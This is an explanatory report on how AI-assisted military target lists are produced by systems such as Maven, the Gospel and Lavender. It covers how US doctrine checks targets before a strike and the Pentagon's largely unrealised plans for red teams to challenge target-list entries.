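# Red-teaming and adversarial review of machine-generated target lists

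## What is a machine-generated target list, and what would it mean to red-team one?

A machine-generated target list is a list of people, objects or places that software has found, scored, assembled or ranked as candidates for attack. People may still approve every entry. The public record is fullest for the United States, whose forces use the Maven Smart System, and for Israel, whose army has used the Gospel and Lavender in Gaza. Red-teaming such a list means giving a separate group the sole job of showing that entries on it are wrong. For example, a man may have been mistaken for someone else who used the same phone, or a building may have stopped being a headquarters years ago.

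Red-teaming is meant to address a problem created by the speed of machine-assisted targeting. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that, according to US officials, US forces used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. At that pace, staff have little time to question any single entry on a target list.

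### From a sensor to a commander's screen

The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines a target broadly, as any entity or object that a commander might engage or act on in some other way. It can be a facility, a person, a piece of equipment or an organisation. A target nomination is a proposal to approve a particular target for attack. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the components of a force, such as its air or land command, send nominations to the joint force commander, whose staff keeps the lists.

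Much of this work now happens in Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes two things that share the name. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, begun in 2017, that among other things produces software for recognising objects in imagery. The Maven Smart System is the platform, built by the data company Palantir, that shows those detections and other data on one map. At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

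Suppose a drone films a truck with a missile launcher on it. A computer-vision model detects the shape and marks it with a yellow box on the operator's screen. An analyst can confirm or reject the label. Three clicks then turn the point on the map into a formal detection and put it in a queue, according to *Kill Chain* (Baker, 2026), an essay that draws on Palantir's demonstrations and on training material for military users. The queue looks like an office project board, with a column for each stage of the process, and the target moves across it from left to right. An algorithm ranks the aircraft and weapons that could hit the target by time, distance and fuel. An officer picks one, and the package goes to another officer for approval or, depending on who is using the system, straight to execution. In May 2026, Palantir's representatives described a still shorter path, in which a person approves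 the target and the software connects the rest of the chain from sensor to weapon (Rozouvan, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*).

It is harder to say how much language models contribute to nominations. Palantir added them in late 2024, years after the detection software, and Baker argues that they summarise documents and answer queries but detect nothing. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, an article of August 2026, write that language models did help to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. In a June court filing, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, stated that Grok, xAI's model, runs inside Maven for purposes that include targeting. The filing does not settle the question because, as Terrill (2026) points out in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury in a Mississippi AI, data center lawsuit*, Stanley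 did not explain how operators used Grok. Baker's account may conflict less with Shoker and Dorsey's than it seems to. A former technology chief of the programme has said, in an interview that CSIS cites, that a language model can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them across time. Those patterns could be enough to move an entry up a list, even if the model detected nothing itself.

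Most of what is publicly known about the Israeli systems comes from journalists and from material that Israeli officers have published or presented. The Gospel marks buildings and Lavender marks people, according to Common Dreams, which cites the Israeli magazine +972, the outlet that disclosed both systems. The Gospel processes surveillance data into lists of structures. These include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the army hits to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. This description comes from Human Rights Watch (2024), which relied on media reports and found less information about how the Gospel works than about how Lavender does.

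Lavender gives residents of Gaza a number for how likely each is to belong to an armed group. It probably uses positive-unlabelled learning. Human Rights Watch traced this method to a 2023 talk by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, who described either Lavender or a similar system. The developers start with people the army already suspects of membership and a much larger population whose status it hasn't determined. The algorithm finds what the suspects have in common and scores everyone else by how closely they resemble them. A book by the unit's commander mentions traits that could raise a score, such as sharing a chat group with a suspect or often changing phones or addresses. Officers then set the score above which a person counts as a target, so the length of the list depends partly on their choice. According to an account on Democracy Now!, the list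 reached as many as 37,000 names.

The army rejects this description. It told the *Guardian* that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, The Conversation reported. Under either description, a reviewer would need to find out why each name was listed.

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, follows one such name through a fictional war, with technologies that Airwars maintains are all in use. A phone enters a zone the military is watching around a disused community centre. Its owner sends a text in a regional dialect, and the automatic translation contains the words "launching soon". Telecoms records tie the phone to a 30-year-old man, Christo, and a scoring system rates him seven out of ten, exactly the threshold for classing him as a member of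 the opposing army. The evidence is a handful of social media posts, contacts among soldiers, six phone calls, and three trips past a base. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, reads part of it, and confirms the score. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

### Found, scored or merely assembled

"AI-generated target" can describe three quite different histories, and a reviewer would need to know which one lies behind an entry.

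Sometimes software finds a target that nobody had on file, such as a truck that a vision model picks out of video. A red team should then question what the object is and what it was doing there, for example whether the truck is a launcher at all, or whether the traffic at a warehouse has an innocent explanation.

Sometimes software scores a person who is already in the population register and phone records, so the score is the only new information. The weak point here is the inference from what sensors can observe, such as calls, contacts and movements, to what they can't, which is membership of an armed group. A pattern used as a stand-in for military status is a proxy signature, and the obvious way to challenge it is to ask how many civilians share it.

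Sometimes the software adds no facts. It only retrieves, ranks and forwards a record that people wrote, perhaps long ago. This seems to be common. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who said that AI mostly helps the US military with unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites come from lists that analysts have compiled over decades. The school in Minab, Iran, that American forces hit on the first day of the war probably came from such a list.

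Errors of this last type are older than the software. In 1999 CIA analysts wanted to nominate a Yugoslav supply directorate in Belgrade as a target. They had a street address but no coordinates, so they worked out a position from three outdated maps, and NATO bombed the Chinese embassy, 440 metres from the building they meant. Baker, who takes the story from the former naval intelligence officer Jon Lindsay, explains that the reviews missed the mistake because each relied on the one before, so one mistake looked like several confirmations. A faster platform would have produced the same target package sooner, with the mistake still in it.

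### How long there is to look

The time available to review a target depends heavily on whether armed forces plan the strike in advance or respond to the target as it appears. Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff can include in a plan. Dynamic targeting covers those that are found, or become worth striking, too late for the plan, usually within the current 24-hour period of operations. The US Air Force says it is a mistake to equate these categories with buildings and vehicles, because planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and a building identified this morning can be a dynamic target.

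The finer categories matter more to a reviewer than the broad ones. Within dynamic targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish unscheduled targets from unanticipated ones, and expect all but the unanticipated ones to have gone through deliberate targeting first. An unscheduled target may therefore have a file that a red team could have challenged weeks before, even if the decision to strike takes minutes. An unanticipated target has no such file, so anyone with doubts must raise them while the target is still in view.

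Reviewers have more time to check a record made years before a war, but that record can also become stale intelligence, information that was true when somebody recorded it but no longer describes the target. So the entries that reviewers have the most time to check include some that most need checking.

### Three activities under one name

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for its own troops and red pieces for the enemy. Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US government, kept the colours and used red for the Soviet Union. The meaning widened after the attacks of September 2001 and the intelligence failures over Iraq, when the US Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth to train officers to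 challenge assumptions in their own side's planning, a task that does not require them to play the enemy. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency had begun using red teams to test the security of classified computer systems, and AI developers later borrowed the term from computer security.

Operation Igloo White, from the Vietnam War, shows how much these activities differ. The US military scattered about 20,000 acoustic and seismic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the jungle route by which North Vietnam supplied its forces in the south. Computers in Thailand used the signals to predict where convoys would be, and aircraft bombed those coordinates. The sensors could detect vibrations but could not distinguish a truck from an ox cart.

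A red team playing the enemy would have asked how to fool the sensors. It might have thought of playing recordings of truck engines and herding animals past the detectors, as the North Vietnamese did. A team doing what AI companies now call red-teaming would have tested the equipment by running trucks and carts past it and counting the mistakes. A team attacking the target list would have taken that night's coordinates and asked what evidence there was, apart from the sensor readings, that trucks were there.

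According to Baker, nobody outside the system had the standing to question its results. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks over the campaign, and the CIA reported that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks believed to exist in all of North Vietnam.

From here on, "red team" means the group that attacks the list, and "model red-teaming" means attacking an AI system in tests to find how it fails. The red team does adversarial review, which means it looks for reasons why an entry is wrong, whereas an ordinary check confirms that the entry meets the requirements.

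### Why a tested model can still produce a wrong entry

Red-teaming of AI models is now so common that it could easily be mistaken for red-teaming of a target list. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking about whether a plan suits its problem, but in AI has narrowed to a search for flaws in individual models, often after the product is finished. They want teams that include lawyers, ethicists and subject experts as well as engineers, and that question every stage of a system's life, from the first decision to use AI at all to the system's retirement.

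That criticism is fair, and it applies with some force to targeting. But the proposed remedy widens the examination from the model to the system, while a target list is what the system produces on a given day. A team could examine every stage of Maven's development without ever opening the file on a particular building.

In Christo's community centre example, a drone shows trucks arriving and four people loading them with crates, and the analyst concludes that the crates hold materiel for attacks. If the crates contain blankets, the nomination is wrong even if the vision model identified every truck, person and crate correctly. No test of the model would have exposed the error, because the model's output didn't include the contents of the crates.

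A scoring system can also perform as well in use as it did in testing and still produce a list that is mostly wrong. Suppose that 2,000 people in a population of 100,000 belong to an armed group, and that a model flags 95 per cent of members and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else, both in testing and in use. It would flag 1,900 members and 4,900 civilians, so 72 per cent of the names on the list would be wrong. The test results alone are not enough to predict this, because the outcome also depends on how rare members are among the people scored.

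Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, a scholar of international law, start from an attacker's legal duties to distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions, and avoid disproportionate harm. They object that the AI companies' safety tests leave out military decision support and international law, and mostly measure models in static conditions, with no commander waiting and no queue of further targets. They think the model should be tested together with its data and interface, the operators, the chain of command, and the speed at which outputs become decisions. A model that supports careful judgement in one headquarters might overwhelm it in another.

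The public evidence on Maven mostly concerns something other than accuracy. CSIS writes that the platform can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its most striking figure is about labour. In army exercises, a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That figure doesn't show how many of the nominations were right.

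The kind of tests Shoker and Dorsey ask for would be a real improvement. They could show whether a given staff, working at a given speed, notices bad entries often enough to make the verification required by law meaningful. They could also help a red team choose where to start. If a detector is known to confuse water tankers with fuel trucks, the team could check the fuel trucks on the list first. But the tests would still produce only a rate, measured over many cases under test conditions. A commander who learns that 3 per cent of entries are wrong still does not know which ones, and has to approve or refuse each entry individually.

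## What checks does a target already pass before it is struck?

Under US doctrine, a nominated target goes through several checks before it is struck. Analysts build a case for the target, intelligence agencies may vet that case, and the command then validates the target and compares it with the no-strike list. A specialist estimates the harm to bystanders, a lawyer advises, and a commander decides. The main public rules are in three Joint Chiefs of Staff documents issued between 2015 and 2018. The military has since replaced at least one of them, so some deadlines and thresholds may have changed.

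A hypothetical example helps show what each check can catch. The US target database lists a building as a barracks, but the soldiers moved out three years ago and a medical charity now runs a clinic there.

### Target development

Targeteers, the US military's targeting specialists, first work out how an enemy's forces function as a system and which parts matter most. They open an electronic target folder for each part that looks worth attacking. The folder records where the target is, what it does for the enemy, what the sources are, and what a strike should achieve. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* gives an example in which the folder has to show that a building is a weapons cache and not a general store full of civilians.

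The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) also requires each command to set up an independent review of its folders. A folder that falls short goes back to its developer with detailed feedback, and once a folder passes, the building becomes a candidate target.

This review mostly tests whether the folder is complete and properly documented. The folder on the barracks could have precise coordinates, well-labelled images and the correct database code for a barracks, and still describe a building that soldiers left three years ago.

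### Vetting by the intelligence agencies

The command can then ask outside agencies whether the intelligence supports the target folder. The standard panel consists of the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. Under the 2016 rules of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the panel reviews nine elements, including the target's identity, location, function and sources. Each agency votes on what its own kind of intelligence shows. It can agree, agree with comments, disagree and give reasons, or abstain because it has no intelligence on the target. If an agency doesn't answer, the command may not record an abstention and must tell the officer who validates the target that a vote is missing. The agencies normally have ten working days, or 48 hours in urgent cases,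 and a session should cover about 20 targets.

Vetting could well save the clinic. An imagery analyst with a recent photograph might see ambulances in the yard and vote against the target. But if no agency has looked at the building since the soldiers left, the panel has only old reports, which all describe it as a barracks.

Once a target is on the list, the agencies normally vet it again only if somebody notices a significant change in what it does. To guard against stale intelligence, each command also sets a limit on the age of the information behind its targets. A target whose information is older than that should come off the list until the agencies have vetted it again, so the protection depends on the limit the command chooses.

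A commander does not have to ask for vetting. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that its importance "cannot be overstated" and advised against skipping it, though they allowed commanders to do so. In their 2018 publication they supported it less strongly, calling it optional and reserving it for targets that the commander thinks staff could easily mischaracterise, or that may serve civilians as well as the military. They argued that vetting every target would strain the agencies and leave less effort for the risky ones. They added that a vote against a target does not restrict the commander's authority to attack it.

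That is a sensible way to ration scarce analysts if commanders can tell which targets are risky. The clinic would probably not be selected, because its file describes an ordinary barracks and omits the one fact that would mark it as high-risk.

Vetting was still optional when American forces hit the school in Minab, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the *Los Angeles Times*. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 the jobs were hard to fill. US Central Command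 reviewed its targets before the war, but when The Decoder wrote, it was unclear whether that review had included vetting.

### Validation

In validation, a senior officer, typically the command's head of operations or a delegate, asks whether striking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The officer relies on the folder, any votes from the agencies, and a legal adviser's recommendation. Despite its name, validation does not establish that the intelligence is right.

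A clinic still listed as a barracks would pass the officer's review, because a barracks is a lawful target and destroying one weakens a garrison. The officer has no reason to ask whether the building is still a barracks, because the people who prepared the folder were supposed to have checked that.

Commands validate a target once for planning and again before they assign forces to attack it. The second validation can catch a change in the campaign's objectives but may miss a change in the building. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Tim Kaine wrote that the Minab school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target even though an analyst had raised concerns in 2019.

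The Joint Chiefs of Staff also caution commanders in their doctrine that removing one seemingly isolated target can make a whole list ineffective, so that planners need a different set of targets to get the same result. This applies to targets that depend on one another, such as those in an electricity grid or an air-defence network. An officer who wants to remove a target may therefore have to justify the effect on the rest of the plan.

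### The no-strike list

Each regional command keeps a no-strike list for the countries it covers. Staff start by searching the target database for codes that mark hospitals, schools, places of worship, refugee camps, dams and other protected places. They add sites that allies, the State Department and others report. They compare the no-strike list with each target list whenever either changes, and check each target against the latest no-strike list before an attack.

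Several rules in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) favour protection. A command can add an at-risk site to the no-strike list before anyone has verified it. In most cases, only the regional commander or a designated representative can remove a site. If a building inside a military base looks like a school or clinic, staff must give it its own record and assume it has a protected function until they confirm otherwise.

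Comparing the target list with the no-strike list can miss mistakes because both come largely from the same database. If the clinic is still coded as a barracks, a search for medical codes will not find it, and the comparison will show no conflict because both lists contain the same mistake. The charity could get the mistake corrected by reporting its address, as long as the report reaches the command and somebody enters it. DIA does check the no-strike records, but mainly for faults such as duplicate entries, mismatched names, wrong codes and imprecise coordinates.

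One rule could remove the evidence that a building was ever protected. Suppose fighters really have taken over a clinic. The command gives it a second, military code and may attack it. If after 12 months the building shows no sign of returning to medical use, the command should have the protected record deleted, which leaves only the military one. Intelligence analysts are supposed to keep the deleted site under review, but if doctors return in month 13 and the analysts miss it, the next comparison of the lists will not show a conflict.

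### Collateral damage estimation

Collateral damage estimation assesses the harm a strike would do to civilians and protected places around a target. A specially trained analyst determines the weapon's hazard distance and marks the area within that distance of the target. If nothing protected lies inside the area, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst moves up through as many as five levels, examining the weapon in more detail and adding restrictions on its use, such as requiring a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is buried.

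At the first three levels, a person standing unprotected at the edge of the hazard area should have less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At the fourth, the blast should do less than 1 per cent structural damage to neighbouring buildings. At the fifth, the analyst estimates casualties from tables of population density. A strike that exceeds the limits set for the operation goes to a higher authority, in some cases the defense secretary or the president.

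The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the method does not account for passing cars, pedestrians whose presence nobody could predict, weapons that malfunction, or explosions that the strike sets off in stored fuel or ammunition. The more serious problem for the clinic is that the method takes the target as given. The first of its five basic questions is whether somebody has positively identified the target, and the 2015 edition reworded that question to clarify that identification is not primarily the estimator's job.

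This is unfortunate, because the estimator may have the best evidence of the mistake. Commands should use imagery no more than 90 days old for the estimate, or 180 days if the commander grants a waiver and nothing suggests that the surroundings have changed. So an analyst could be looking at a recent picture of the clinic while calculating the danger to the shops next door. The analyst would count civilians inside the target if its record showed that it served both civilians and the military, but a record that calls it a barracks gives no reason to. An alert analyst might still notice a queue of patients and speak up, but that would be luck, since the task was to assess the neighbouring buildings.

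### Legal review

A military lawyer advises both the officer who validates a target and the commander who approves the strike. The lawyer considers whether the target is a lawful military objective, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and what restrictions should apply. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require a legal adviser to be immediately available and want commanders at every level to consult one.

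The law is well suited to catching outdated intelligence. Whether a building is a military objective depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack, so a barracks may stop being a military objective when the troops leave. If it becomes apparent that a target is no longer lawful, the attackers must cancel or suspend the strike.

But the lawyer usually learns about the circumstances from the target folder. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* reproduces an outline of US targeting by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, in which the lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of different strikes would be. That advice concerns a target that has already been identified. Military experts told Albergotti that the Minab site would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. They were probably right, and a lawyer would have insisted on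 removing it, but the difficulty was in recognizing that it was a school.

### The commander's approval

Targeteers first condense each target's folder into a short brief, and planners present the plan with the reasons behind it. The commander then receives a draft list of targets in order of priority and can approve, reject or change it. The clinic, misidentified as a barracks, might reach the commander as one line among hundreds, with a good reason for attacking a barracks.

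After targets are approved, reviewers check them again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, former military leaders told Albergotti. During operations, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect staff to ask whether planned targets still contribute to the objectives and whether their locations are accurate. The intelligence agencies should also be able to raise concerns again, especially if a long time has passed since validation. These checks are good opportunities to catch outdated intelligence. For targets planned in advance, however, doctrine describes the final steps as confirming, verifying and validating earlier decisions, although they can end in cancellation.

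The rank needed to approve a strike has varied widely. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations in Afghanistan, says the four-star head of Central Command had to approve every bomb early in that war. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, that in 2015 planners in the campaign against Islamic State in Syria could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target. More recently, current and former officials told ProPublica that the Trump administration had lowered the level at which officers can authorise lethal force and broadened the categories of targets.

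Deptula blamed a 45-day wait on a rule that certain strikes needed complete certainty of no collateral damage. The wait doesn't show that the target received 45 days of scrutiny, because a staff could spend weeks satisfying that rule without checking whether the target was what the file claimed.

### When a target appears during operations

These checks are most complete in deliberate targeting. In dynamic targeting, staff sometimes have only minutes to find a target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon and engage. They still validate the target, check it against the no-strike list and estimate collateral damage, but faster. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that an aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons can find, identify and attack a target with much less coordination than usual. Vetting is hard to fit in because even the urgent procedure allows the agencies 48 hours, although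 a command can ask for a quicker answer.

In the faster process, somebody is observing the target as it is now, so they are less likely to miss that a building changed hands three years ago. The greater danger is that observers misread what they see, as the analyst in the earlier example did with the crates at the community centre.

Automation can weaken this advantage by making old information look current. In a 2018 publication, the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of weather data that passes from one machine to another. The person who finally receives it may not know its limitations or whether a specialist has reviewed it, and may make a risky decision based on expired information. The Joint Chiefs recommend asking specialists whether automated data is suitable. A detection or score from a platform like Maven raises the same concern, with more at stake.

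### What is known about Israeli review

Much less is public about how Israel's army reviews targets. The public record contains no Israeli equivalent of the American instructions, which set out panels, votes and deadlines.

The army says that human analysts make the final decision on targets and that their decisions comply with the law of armed conflict, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In its statement to the *Guardian* describing Lavender as a database, the army also said that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own directives.

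If analysts do this thoroughly, the Israeli procedure could go further than American validation, because they might reassess the intelligence independently. But the statement does not specify what evidence the analysts must consult, how long they have, or what happens when they disagree with the system. An intelligence officer who used Lavender described a much less thorough check to +972, which took about 20 seconds per name and was mostly to make sure that the target was a man. Both accounts could be accurate, since one concerns what the directives require and the other what an officer did under pressure. Such a check would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male civilian whose contacts and movements resembled a fighter's.

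### How close the checks come to adversarial review

A check counts as adversarial review if the reviewers are not the people who developed the target, they look for reasons it could be wrong, and they re-examine the intelligence behind it. The table applies these three tests to the American process.

| Check | Independent of those who built the target? | Looks for disproof? | Reopens the intelligence? |
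|---|---|---|---|
| Target development | No, apart from a review of the folder | No | It assembles the intelligence |
| Vetting | Yes, though agencies may be judging their own reports | Partly: agencies can disagree | Yes, when the commander asks for it |
| Validation | Partly: a senior officer in the same command | Only on objectives and law | No |
| No-strike check | Partly: a separate list, largely from the same database | Yes, for protected sites already recorded | No |
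| Collateral damage estimation | Partly: a separately trained analyst | No | Only for the surroundings |
| Legal review | Partly: a separate profession, usually in the same command | Yes, on the law | Not as a rule |
| Commander's approval | No | Not as a rule | Not as a rule |

Vetting and legal review are arguably adversarial already. The agencies that vet targets sit outside the command and are not responsible for carrying out its campaign. They must vote only on accuracy, not on whether attacking the target is a good idea. They must explain a vote against, and the vote stays on the target's record. Lawyers have a professional duty to the law and can advise against a strike that everyone else in the room wants. Anyone who has seen a lawyer or an imagery analyst stop a bad nomination might wonder what a red team would add.

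The claim is weaker for legal review. A good lawyer may well ask when anyone last saw soldiers at the barracks, as a red team would. But the lawyer's job is to apply the law to the facts in the folder. Unless the folder looks suspicious, a lawyer can do that job properly and still approve an attack on the clinic.

Vetting comes closer to adversarial review, and the differences are more subtle. In their 2016 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ask the agencies to compare the target with their own intelligence and confirm that it performs the function listed in the database. An agency may therefore be checking a target's folder against the same reports that went into it. DIA's position is particularly awkward because it votes on targets and is also a main source of the military intelligence behind them.

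A reviewer's instructions also affect the outcome. Suppose an agency has three reports on the clinic, all more than three years old and all describing a barracks. A reviewer told to confirm the building's function could reasonably concur, but one told to find out why the entry might be wrong would see that nobody has reported a soldier there in three years and would ask for a new photograph. If the agency had no reports at all, the rules would require it to abstain, and the target could still go forward. A red team would treat the lack of supporting intelligence as a reason to object.

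American targets go through serious checks, but none of these checks, as written, gives anyone the job of proving a target-list entry wrong. Vetting is close enough to adversarial review that a command might not need a new organisation to do it. The command could ask the vetting agencies to argue against a target and to count missing or old evidence against it. It would also have to send them some targets that nobody considers risky, because the clinic's file contained no warning.

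## Who has proposed a separate team to attack target lists, and what became of the idea?

The Pentagon proposed assigning someone to argue that a target is wrong. An Air Force review recommended this in 2021, after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and in 2022 the Pentagon extended the idea to the whole targeting process. By late 2024, at least three commands had hired people for the work. Since then, the Pentagon has lost most of its civilian-harm staff, and the Senate's 2026 proposals on military AI rely on other safeguards.

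### A devil's advocate in the strike cell

In August 2021, US forces in Afghanistan had intelligence that someone would use a Toyota Corolla in an attack. According to CBS News, on 29 August they tracked a Corolla for eight hours and then struck it, believing that its driver threatened Kabul airport. The driver was an aid worker, and seven of the ten people killed were children.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, led the review. He found no violation of law and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs. Over those eight hours, the people watching the car came to see an aid worker's errands as preparations for an attack. The full report is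 classified, so the public knows its recommendations mainly from what Said and other officials told reporters.

Army Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) reports that a review of the strike recommended a red team for self-defence strikes that forces carry out quickly. This would place somebody with the strike team whose job is to question its conclusions. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin endorsed the review, and its recommendations went to the commanders of Central Command and Special Operations Command.

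A red-team member could have asked what an aid worker's day would look like from the air, and whether anything in the eight hours of video ruled out that explanation. Answering would have required only a second look at the intelligence the team already had. The review claimed only that a red team might help.

Said also repeatedly advised against extrapolating from a "very unique" strike, which took place under high threat and in little time, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*. But the error was not unusual. Crootof (2026), a law professor, finds the same bias in the 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people. Her article, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, also cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and attributed half of the civilian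 harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. If that is right, a devil's advocate would be useful well beyond urgent strikes.

### What the Pentagon planned in 2022

Red-teaming is one of the main methods the Pentagon's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) sets out for reducing the risk of misidentifying targets, the fifth of its eleven objectives. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered the plan in January 2022, two months after the *New York Times* reported that the military had hidden the effects of a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, that killed dozens of civilians. The department published it that August.

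Action 5.a required the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function, to write red-teaming policies and procedures to counter cognitive biases throughout the targeting process. The plan described red-teaming as an independent function that commands would sometimes carry out as a deliberate step in the targeting cycle, but that is "continuous in nature". A team working on those terms could review a target folder months before a strike, while there was still time to request a new photograph.

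Action 5.f defined a red team for the military's joint intelligence doctrine as a group of trained members who could independently explore alternatives in plans and operations from the perspectives of adversaries, the civilian environment and others. The team could act as a devil's advocate and "generalized contrarian", but would normally support plans, operations and intelligence. Smaller tactical headquarters could assemble one when they needed it.

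This definition is broader than adversarial review of a target list, because it combines playing the enemy with challenging one's own side. A team could meet it by spending a year studying how an adversary might respond to a campaign, without reviewing any target folders. The purpose of Objective 5 suggests that the team should review the folders, but the wording doesn't guarantee that it will see them or require a commander to answer its objections. The drafters said they wanted commanders to be able to adapt the process to the mission.

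Two less prominent actions would have given a red team grounds for objecting to a target. Action 5.c asked each command for a policy on positive identification, covering the sources behind an identification and how certain staff should be of a target's location and function. Action 5.e asked the Joint Staff to standardise the words that operations and intelligence staff use for degrees of certainty. In the case of the clinic that the database still lists as a barracks, if the command's policy required recent evidence of a building's use, a reviewer could object that the folder contained none, without having to prove that the building was a clinic.

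The plan also tasked the Army, working with the Joint Staff, with establishing a school as the department's main training centre for red teams (Action 5.j). The school would also develop best practice for both low-intensity and high-intensity conflicts. High-intensity conflicts are harder for a red team because a large war produces many more targets than a counterterrorism campaign.

Under the plan, eight commands would each get two red-team posts starting in fiscal year 2023: European, Africa, Central, Indo-Pacific, Special Operations, Cyber, Strategic and Space Command. These made up 16 of the plan's 166 new posts. Every combatant command would eventually have four, as would each subordinate command responsible for joint fires, meaning attacks that combine the weapons of several services. A study of staffing needs was to confirm the numbers. It is unclear whether even four people could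 keep up with a machine-generated list.

The plan put its first red-teamers where planners expected to need them. Southern Command, which covers Central and South America and the Caribbean, was not among the first eight, but it has since begun one of the deadliest new campaigns. It has killed more than 200 people at sea on suspicion of trafficking drugs, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

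Objective 5 does not mention AI, which the plan describes elsewhere as a technology that might help reduce civilian harm. The Pentagon designed its red teams to correct the mistakes of people who had grown too sure of a target, whereas the current worry is about software that proposes targets too quickly.

### What existed by the end of 2024

In December 2023 Austin approved the Department of Defense's Instruction 3000.17, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), which set standing policy, responsibilities and procedures. The Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023) called its approval a key part of carrying out the plan.

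The instruction mattered less to red-teaming than to other reforms. The plan specified what the instruction should cover for targeting, data and investigations, but Objective 5 set no such requirement and left red-teaming to joint doctrine and each command's own policies. Red-teaming therefore avoided some of the delay when the instruction came out 16 months after the plan, but it became more dependent on individual commanders. The instruction's continued existence is also weak evidence that anyone is still red-teaming targets.

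*Tracking Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan (CHMR-AP)* (Hunke, Shiel and Voss, 2024) is the best public account of what followed. They wrote it for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, and the Stimson Center, a research institute. They drew on interviews with unnamed defence officials, public documents, and official events where remarks could be used but not attributed. Voss had helped to draft the plan at the Pentagon, so the study isn't wholly detached, though it is often critical.

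The researchers found that the Army had opened the school in 2023 with $5 million, and that the first class met that August. The Army had closed its previous red-team school for lack of money in 2021, the year of the Kabul strike. Some combatant commands, including Central, European and Africa Command, had hired red-team staff. The Joint Staff had put the new definition into its intelligence doctrine. It had also updated its targeting doctrine, but the Pentagon refused to give the researchers a copy, so they could not tell what had changed.

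Hunke and colleagues could not establish the status of many actions under Objective 5 because officials either declined to comment or did not know whether the work was happening. The school taught students much about cognitive bias, but it was unclear how much it taught about the biases that lead to civilian deaths. The researchers urged the Army to measure whether the training reduced misidentification and to report the results to Congress and the public.

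By late 2024 there were posts, a course and a definition. The largest gap in the record is that the study describes no target that a red team had challenged, let alone one that a commander withdrew as a result. A defence official told the researchers that every action in the plan was complete or moving towards completion, but other officials warned that some of the department's monitoring was box-ticking.

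A legal change in the same period may help a future red team more than the definition does. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to say that commanders must presume people and objects to be protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The 2016 version had said that the law contained no presumption of civilian status. A reviewer can now argue that an entry without good evidence should be rejected by default.

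### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The department began to shrink its civilian-harm work in early 2025. Published figures for the staff losses differ mainly because they count different groups. Across the whole department, the number of people working on civilian harm fell from about 200 to under 40. At the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the Army-run centre meant to provide training and analysis, it fell from 40 to nine. At Central Command it fell from ten to one.

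The smaller groups are probably part of the larger one, so adding the losses together would count some of them twice. Each group lost roughly three-quarters to nine-tenths of its staff.

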